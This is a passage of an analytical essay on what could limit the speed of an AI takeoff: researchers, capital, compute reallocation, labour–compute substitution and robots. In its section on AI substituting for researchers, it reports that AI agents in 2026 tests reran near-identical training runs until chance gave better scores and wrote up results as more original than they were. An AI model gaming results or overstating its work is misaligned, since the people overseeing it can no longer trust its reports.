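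Fewer Americans are now training to be programmers. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell more than 12 percent in a year and 18 percent in two, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released in October 2026 and reported by Business Standard. Those figures imply a fall of about 7 percent in the first year, so the decline is speeding up. Graduate enrollment fell 27 percent over the two years. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts total undergraduate enrollment up 0.6 percent, so students are choosing other subjects or shorter courses rather than giving up on college.

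The most likely reason for the undergraduate decline is that students expect fewer jobs for new programmers. Someone who looks only at the number of graduates in 2030 could easily mistake this for American universities losing the ability to train programmers, even though they taught many more in 2024. If demand for programmers recovers, employers may face a real shortage for several years, especially if universities have cut teaching posts.

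The graduate figures are harder to interpret. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists costs and new limits on federal loans alongside uncertainty about AI. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so visa rules probably matter too.

A fall in enrollment does not necessarily mean fewer future researchers. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that the number of graduate students in science, engineering and health fell from about 818,100 in 2024 to 796,300 in 2025. The whole decline was among master's students, whose number fell 5 percent, to 481,200. The number of other graduate students, mostly working towards doctorates, seems to have risen slightly.

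### AI as a substitute for researchers

Employers can also replace scarce researchers with software. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) listed this among the adjustments that forecasters neglect. Software already does much of the programming in AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that most people its author meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems.

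Choosing and carrying out a whole research project is harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for experiments.

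The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

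In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it hadn't seen. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent before adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. A company that used such agents would need researchers to check their work, which would reduce the saving.

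Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still didn't match it. This suggests that they have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two models and four others fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, though it tested them on Epoch's general work rather than on inventing training methods.

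These tests are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 couldn't replace a research team working on such questions, but much weaker evidence about models in 2027. Together, Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI covered only three research questions, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The human standard was also high. Epoch AI compared each model with one successful paper, although many human projects fail too. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

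Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of this progress may come from improving well-defined measures, which AI agents already do well. If so, agents could replace a large share of research labour while still failing tests of open-ended research.

Even partial automation changes which people are scarce. Suppose engineering takes 60 percent of a researcher's time and AI takes over all of it. The researcher can then run 2.5 times as many projects, and the company needs fewer engineers for each one. People who choose good projects become more valuable because each of them directs more work. The company would also need about 2.5 times as much computing power for experiments, unless AI could complete each project with fewer experiments.

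## Capital

A company that runs 2.5 times as many experiments has to pay for the extra computing, often long before the results earn anything. The money comes from investors, lenders, or the profits of older businesses such as online search. Capital differs from the other inputs because its supply depends directly on how much demand people expect for AI. An investor who expects AI to sell well can move money into it within weeks, and can stop just as quickly, whereas a turbine factory can make only so many turbines next year, whatever its owner thinks of AI.

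When AI companies can't raise money, it is often because investors expect too few customers, and that forecast may be wrong. TSMC's decision to hold investment flat after ChatGPT came out reflected a similar forecast of low demand. Capital itself would be a bottleneck if investors believed in the demand but already held as much AI risk as they could bear, or if AI companies needed more money than the economy could supply.

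### Forecasts that compute would become unaffordable

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, had cost about $10 million. A company would spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach the limit in about four years. The US government could spend 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, which would extend the trend by a little over a year.

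In *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Washington research center CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend. They calculated that the largest training run would cost $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two to three years.

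Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI that transforms the economy. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Spending would then double about every two years, to $100 billion in 2040, and eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen and three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra thought the billion-dollar run was a little less likely.

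In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. Their median forecasts implied that this cost would then double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. But those costs were flat because companies had little reason yet to expect a bigger model to be profitable, not because they lacked money. Google had spent $16.6 billion on research in 2017 alone.

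Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but we can estimate it. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5e26 FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 1e15 operations a second. If it averages 40 percent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, the run cost about $700 million. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and companies may have done larger runs in secret.

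| Forecast | Largest training run | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Private limit of $20 billion, reached in 2022 or 2023 | About $700 million |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Trend breaks by about 2025 | It broke, but compute still grew fivefold a year |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | Somewhat less, on public evidence |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by 2024; about $300 million by 2050 | Already above the 2050 figure |

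Carey was right that the trend would break, as were Lohn and Musser. Growth in compute slowed from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold. But it slowed long before spending reached the limits they described, so those limits remain untested. Readers who concluded that developers would soon stop scaling were wrong. The largest known run used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost perhaps 150 times as much.

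Cotra came closest. Scott Alexander, in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, judged that Cotra's inputs were more or less right except for the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra's spending path also fits newer projections. Epoch AI expects the largest cluster of 2030 to cost around $200 billion. A two-month training run would take up about a thirtieth of the cluster's five-year life, or about $7 billion of its cost, and Cotra's path gives a little under $6 billion for that year.

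### Hyperscaler investment

Single training runs are a small part of what companies now spend on AI. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That three-month total exceeds what Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. The four companies plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gets a similar figure by extending the trend since GPT-4.

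These sums already exceed spending on the national projects that forecasters used for comparison. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak and NASA about 0.8 percent during the Apollo program, according to Epoch AI. On the same basis, the four companies will invest about 2.4 percent in 2026, though some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary computing. The forecasters' comparisons were too low because they reflected what taxpayers would spend on a project that earned nothing, while companies expect to rent out their data centers.

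### Why Anthropic bought less compute than it might need

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the company wasn't buying more compute. Amodei expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center", probably within one to three years. Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Anthropic had announced $50 billion of spending on data centers, while Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 alone.

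In Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei starts his answer with Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order the compute for 2027 immediately and commit to years of payments. If it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and earned only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The annual shortfall of $200 billion would be twenty times Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2026.

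Amodei was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Large companies need legal and security reviews before they adopt new software, and an AI-invented drug still has to go through clinical trials. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or five at most.

An example shows why such a company might buy less compute than it expects to need. In Amodei's illustrative figures, a company uses half its compute for research, and each $50 billion of the rest supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of total compute therefore brings in $1.50 if there is enough demand. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue estimates a 50 percent chance that demand will grow tenfold a year for two years, a 30 percent chance of fivefold growth and a 20 percent chance of threefold growth. The table shows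 its yearly profit or loss in billions of dollars.

| Buys enough compute for | Cost | Demand of $1 trillion | Demand of $250 billion | Demand of $90 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion of revenue | 667 | +333 | −417 | −577 | −74 |
| $250 billion of revenue | 167 | +83 | +83 | −77 | +51 |
| $90 billion of revenue | 60 | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |

The company does best on average by buying a quarter of the compute it would need in the most likely case. The newsvendor rule gives the same answer, because a dollar of unused compute loses twice as much as a dollar of used compute earns. If the chances were 70, 20 and 10 percent, the largest purchase would earn the most on average, $92 billion against $67 billion for the middle one, but it would carry a 30 percent chance of a loss that would destroy the company.

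Dwarkesh Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses could put them to work itself, for instance on AI research. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of research compute brings less progress than the one before. Patel's objection still partly holds, because the example treats unused compute as worthless. A company could use it for research or rent it out, though rents would be low if every AI company had overestimated demand at once.

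So far Anthropic seems to have erred in the other direction. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a projection of $10.9 billion for the second, an annual rate of about $44 billion. Tenfold growth from January would have brought the rate to only about $24 billion by the middle of the second quarter.

Anthropic also projected its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million. Amodei had told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because customers then use compute it had meant for research. An unexpected profit at an AI company can therefore be a sign that its research is short of chips.

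### The case that capital will bind

Investment can't keep growing at its current pace for long unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. If the four companies' spending kept rising 84 percent a year, it would reach $4.5 trillion in 2029, or 15 percent of today's US GDP. Growth of only about 37 percent would bring it to $1 trillion in 2027, but even that rate, if sustained, would bring it to $2.6 trillion in 2030, more than 8 percent of today's GDP. Amodei expected the whole industry's yearly compute bill to reach several trillion dollars by 2028 or 2029.

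The hyperscalers are also running out of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion. To invest $1 trillion in 2027, the four would have to spend about $350 billion more than they did in the past year. Doing so without outside money would require roughly 40 percent more cash income.

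Otherwise they will need to borrow or sell shares. 张 reports that Microsoft has been issuing bonds. Google has also promised $924 billion of future purchases and has $152 billion in leases that haven't started and other obligations. Many of these commitments will be as hard to escape as ordinary debt if demand is lower than expected.

In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), four Microsoft researchers warn that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit. They use the warning to introduce a paper about using chips more efficiently, and they offer no data on investors. Their results also suggest that this efficiency can substitute for capital. When Microsoft separated short requests from long ones, it needed only about half as many chips to serve the same traffic.

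Deals between suppliers and their customers make demand harder to judge. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing. Amazon's money could cover at most 30 percent of that, and the rest has to come from customers or other investors. The deal averages $11 billion a year, about 6 percent of the cloud unit's current sales, so it can't explain most of the unit's demand. But Anthropic has similar contracts with other suppliers, for at least $389.9 billion in all. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, several hyperscalers would lose a large customer at the same time, and Amazon would also lose money on its Anthropic shares.

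Investors already want more evidence that AI will be profitable. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that analysts couldn't yet connect AI investment to appreciable returns. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes part of the fall to slowing growth in search, which investors fear AI will replace. Slower search growth also matters for financing, because profits from search help pay for Google's data centers.

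If investors did withdraw, AI progress might slow less than one would expect. Scott Alexander, who acknowledged that he hadn't thought about the question much, guessed that the delay would be a year or two, because Google could buy its failed rivals' data centers cheaply and hire their researchers. Another commenter objected that companies would also stop building chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. That seems right, and the more progress depends on new chips, the longer the delay would be.

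### The case that revenue will pay for expansion

AI companies and their suppliers are also earning much more. In the third quarter of 2026, sales grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud unit and 48 percent at Microsoft's. Google's cloud business had customer orders worth $462 billion in April, nearly double the previous quarter's total, according to Fortune (2026). Some of those orders probably come from AI developers that still depend on investors, and these are weaker evidence than sales to banks or hospitals.

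Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The figures seem to cover the first half of 2026, since the two quarterly figures add up to $15.7 billion. Most of the loss is probably an accounting charge rather than money spent. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that such a charge made up $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025, and that the company expected an operating profit in the second quarter.

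Amazon's cloud unit provides a rough check on whether investment is paying off. A year ago it was investing about $100 billion a year, and its annual sales have since grown by about $52 billion. If those added sales continue for the five or six years that servers usually last, they will total well over twice the investment, before electricity and staff costs. But the unit now invests about $200 billion a year. Amazon expects its cloud sales to grow by more than 40 percent in 2027. Growth of 40 percent would add about $74 billion, or 37 cents for each dollar invested, compared with 52 cents over the past year. Some of the new money pays for buildings that will open later, so the return may recover. If it keeps falling, Amazon will depend more on investors' patience.

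### Signs of a capital shortage

If AI companies cut their investment, the following signs would help to show why.

| Sign | Capital is short | Demand is low | Chips or power are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers waiting for compute | Many | Few | Many |
| Rental price of AI chips | High | Falling | High |
| Chipmakers' order books | Shrinking | Shrinking | Full |
| Interest rates for AI borrowers, compared with others | Rising | Rising | Steady |

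Late 2026 looks most like the last column. Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Rental prices for AI chips were high, and TSMC couldn't fill all its orders.

The case for a capital limit would be stronger if hyperscalers had to pay much higher interest or cancelled chip orders while their customers were still waiting. It would be weaker if their cash income grew by 40 percent or more in 2027, or if Anthropic met its commitments mainly with money from customers. Anthropic's share sale will also test how much risk investors are willing to take, although a poor result could simply mean they expect less demand than Anthropic does.

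## Using bottleneck estimates in forecasts of takeoff speed

A shortage matters to a takeoff only if it lasts for a large part of the takeoff. Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace of AI progress for three years. A takeoff that would have taken ten years now takes eleven and a half, while one that would have taken one year takes two, because all of it falls within the shortage. A forecaster should therefore compare each input's lead time with the length of the takeoff before considering how severe the shortage is.

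| Input | Extra supply within six months | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Rented generators; data centers that use less at peak hours | Small gas turbines, solar, batteries, some large gas plants | Power stations and transmission lines of every kind |
| Chips and memory | Chips that other users give up | Output of fabs already under construction | More lithography machines, perhaps new chipmakers |
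| Data | Synthetic text and checkable tasks | Expert work on a large scale; three rounds of yearly results | Results of most slow trials |
| Researchers | Recruits from nearby fields; AI agents | Recruits with practice on large training runs | Several classes of new graduates |
| Capital | Money moved from other investments | Revenue from AI products | Limited mainly by the size of the economy |

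In six months, developers can get little beyond what already exists, so a very fast takeoff depends on how well AI can use existing chips and power stations. In ten years, nearly every input in the table can expand. The method is slightly circular, because the length of the takeoff also depends on the shortages. A forecaster can guess the length, see which inputs could grow in that time, and then revise the guess.

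### AI research with a fixed stock of chips

When AI systems learn to do AI research, a company gains a great deal of labour but still has the same chips. The effect on progress depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often model this with a CES formula, named for its constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is the total research input, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the labour of human and AI researchers. All three start at 1. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so σ is 0.83 when ρ is −0.2 and 0.5 when ρ is −1.

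If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and R approaches K·2^(−1/ρ). Unlimited AI labour then multiplies research input by at most 2^5 = 32 when ρ is −0.2, and by at most 2 when ρ is −1. Tripling compute triples both of these limits.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1, compute tripled | ρ = −0.2, compute tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
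| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 6.0 | 25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | 6 | 96 |

A company would need about 14,000 times as much labour to get even halfway to the ceiling of 32. Once it has 100 times as much labour, tripling compute helps more than a further tenfold increase in labour.

"Unlimited labour" also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing the AI research each chip can do and leaving fewer tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so a company with millions of AI programmers may still have to wait for a few people to choose the next project. The model excludes compute shortages by design, so its conditions for a takeoff may be necessary but are not sufficient.

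A 32-fold speed-up also wouldn't last, because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling research input eventually triples algorithmic efficiency, so that developers need a third as much compute to train an equally good model. Efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. A permanent 32-fold rise in research input therefore adds about 3.2 years of normal algorithmic progress, and a twofold rise adds about seven and a half months. After that, algorithms improve only as fast as research inputs grow.

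### How well labour can replace compute

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examines whether limited compute would stop a takeoff that comes from better algorithms alone. It starts from economists' estimates of how well labour and capital replace each other in ordinary industries, then argues that AI research has more room for substitution because clever researchers can learn more from fewer and smaller experiments. On this view, compute is more likely to become a bottleneck late in a takeoff than at the start. The evidence is indirect, because the estimates come from industries where the mix of labour and capital changed only moderately, and they are a weak guide to a thousandfold change.

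In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations of staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, labour and compute are probably easy to substitute for each other. They estimated σ this way at 2.58, which means there is no ceiling.

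The paper then adjusts for the growing size of models. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its newest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. With experiments measured this way, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments. Even at the top of the 95 percent range, using the wider of the paper's two error estimates, σ is about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about six with equal weights.

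We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This means the number of full-size experiments in their data never changes, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and training compute for experiments, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The method uses only relative changes, so a wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant. But if it drifted over the decade, both estimates of σ are unreliable.

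Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed, and measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The researchers set the return to research at 1 and the last number at 6.5. With these values, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent to reach the threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which Anthropic's models had gained 16 points. That is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and the researchers think the engineers exaggerated.

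This result is less reassuring than it looks. The return of 1 assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent, so the acceleration would already sustain itself. The 9 percent is also an average over about a year and a half, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 percent per point.

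METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence on how much AI was speeding up research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators found that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and they observed no bottleneck that would stop it.

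If half of normal progress comes from compute and half from algorithms, doubling the total with compute on trend requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. With ρ = −1 and no extra research compute, AI labour could make them improve at most twice as fast. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic version of the model. It isn't strong evidence, because at the bottom of the range algorithms would be improving only 1.6 times as fast, and because Anthropic was also getting much more compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was reportedly doubling its spending on compute between the first and second quarters of 2026. Outsiders also can't check the details, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

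### More compute without more chips

The CES ceiling applies to a fixed amount of compute, but a single company can get more compute even when the world's supply is fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the AI laboratories within Google and Meta brings the total to somewhat less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommended videos and advertisements, and served other cloud customers. The three companies could double or triple their share by outbidding these users, even if no new chips were made.

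Such transfers can happen quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic had started the year with the equivalent of a million H100s or a little more, so Colossus 1 alone added up to 30 percent. But the deal moved chips from one leading developer to another, so it didn't increase their combined computing power.

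A developer can also move its own chips from serving customers to research. If it uses half its compute for research, it can double its research compute by closing its products, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A company might accept this if it expected to build a far better model within six months, but probably couldn't if it expected to need three years.

Some of the room for leading AI companies to expand their share of the world's compute will be gone before a takeoff starts. Dylan Patel said in August 2026 that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had 15 to 20 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the stock triples in 2026, their share will reach a little under 30 percent. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20 percent and grow a third faster than the industry have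 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent within five.

Once reallocation is complete, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the world would have to more than double its investment in AI annually, which today's economy couldn't support for long. Forecasts that include reallocation should therefore treat it as a one-time increase in compute, not as a higher growth rate.

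### What slower compute growth would cost

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress if AI labour doesn't make up for it. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

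In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and experiments are the only thing that improves algorithms. Faster compute growth therefore helps twice, through bigger training runs and through more experiments. Since both compute and time horizons have grown at steady rates, the model implies

growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, getting from tasks that take an eight-hour day to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires 4.4 doublings. At seven months each, that takes two and a half years, and at fourteen months each, it takes five.

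The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the old trend suggests. The higher success rate is delayed more because a larger share of the progress needed to reach it falls in the slow years.

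A test of the model compared different sizes of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, a given increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by roughly the same proportion across about four orders of magnitude. The gains seemed to tail off slightly for the largest models. If that pattern is real, the delays are longer still, and the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

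The bigger uncertainty comes from assuming that labour doesn't limit algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, the result changes little. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they deliberately rule out a software intelligence explosion in the model, and METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research. The estimate is best read as what happens if AI's contribution to research stops growing.

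### Robots

A takeoff that needs new fabs and power stations also needs people to build them, unless robots can do the work. Low robot output in the past is poor evidence of how fast factories could make robots, because robots that couldn't handle unfamiliar objects had few buyers. Better AI could quickly increase demand. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who is sceptical about fast takeoff, expects AI to control robots at roughly human speed in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, by the end of 2027.

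Even if robot production grows rapidly, it could take years to relieve a labor shortage. Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year. They would have made 700,000 after three years, fewer than the number of electricians in the United States, and about 100 million after ten. If output triples every year, the three-year total is 1.3 million and the ten-year total is nearly 3 billion. At either rate, robots would do little to relieve a shortage of construction workers during a three-year takeoff but might remove it during a ten-year one. Makers of cars and appliances could divert motors, batteries and assembly lines to robots in the early years, which would raise first-year output more than the growth rate.

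*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", a sustained acceleration in the growth of industry. Its model of research combines cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment through a version of the CES formula with ρ = 0, which puts no ceiling on research effort. The weight on cognitive labour is 0.7, because about 70 percent of American research spending goes on labour. In this model, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labour raises research effort 25-fold. But a share measured at today's prices is a poor guide to the effect of a very large change, as with the cost share of German gas. If laboratories can't get enough equipment, the true gain could be much smaller.

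### The dispute over takeoff speed

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that the more productive AI becomes, the more everything else will hold it back. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of regulatory approval will limit how many reach patients. Inefficient sectors such as government tend to become a larger part of the economy as the efficient ones get cheaper. Where people and AI work together, the weakest member may set the pace, and that will increasingly be the person. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread through the economy. Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point.

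These are good reasons to expect a delay between a better model and a richer economy, but they matter less for AI research itself. A developer testing a new training method doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer who understands it. Slow adoption affects a takeoff mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips. This effect is strong in a takeoff of five or ten years but weak in one that runs on chips the developers already have.

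In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years and doubts that better AI could keep finding enough improvements with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks companies will probably automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. The analogy supports a slow transformation of the economy better than it supports slow AI research.

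Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues for a faster takeoff in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Until recently, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Part of the evidence is how much AI companies use their own systems. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Among OpenAI researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures show demand for AI labour rather than its effect on progress, since researchers may use far more of something that helps only a little.

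Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. AI is best at well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, which leaves out much of what people value in mathematics, such as new concepts. But AI developers mostly want methods that work, and a computer can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. An automated search through thousands of modest ideas might therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

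One objection is that good measures and good data are the hard part. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that developers already have measures such as pretraining loss. Patel also paid for a study of datasets and model designs released between 2019 and 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the better data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without experts in other fields. These replies answer the objection well for pretraining, but much less well for tasks where experts disagree or results take a year. AI agents also still fell well short of human researchers in 2026 tests of open-ended research.

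Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that compute, experiments and all other inputs do not run short.

### A worked forecast

Patel expects a future model to compress into one year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. This suggests a convenient way to define the length of a takeoff, as the time developers would take, after AI can do their research, to make progress that would have taken six years at the old pace.

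Progress here means growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5-fold better hardware, 2.5-fold more investment and threefold better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold in a normal year and 9^6, or about 531,000-fold, in six normal years.

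Let g be the yearly growth in compute, b the one-time gain from taking chips from other users, and s the multiple by which AI labour raises research input for a given amount of compute. After t years,

training compute = b·g^t

algorithmic efficiency = 1 + b·s·(g^t − 1)·(ln 3/ln g)

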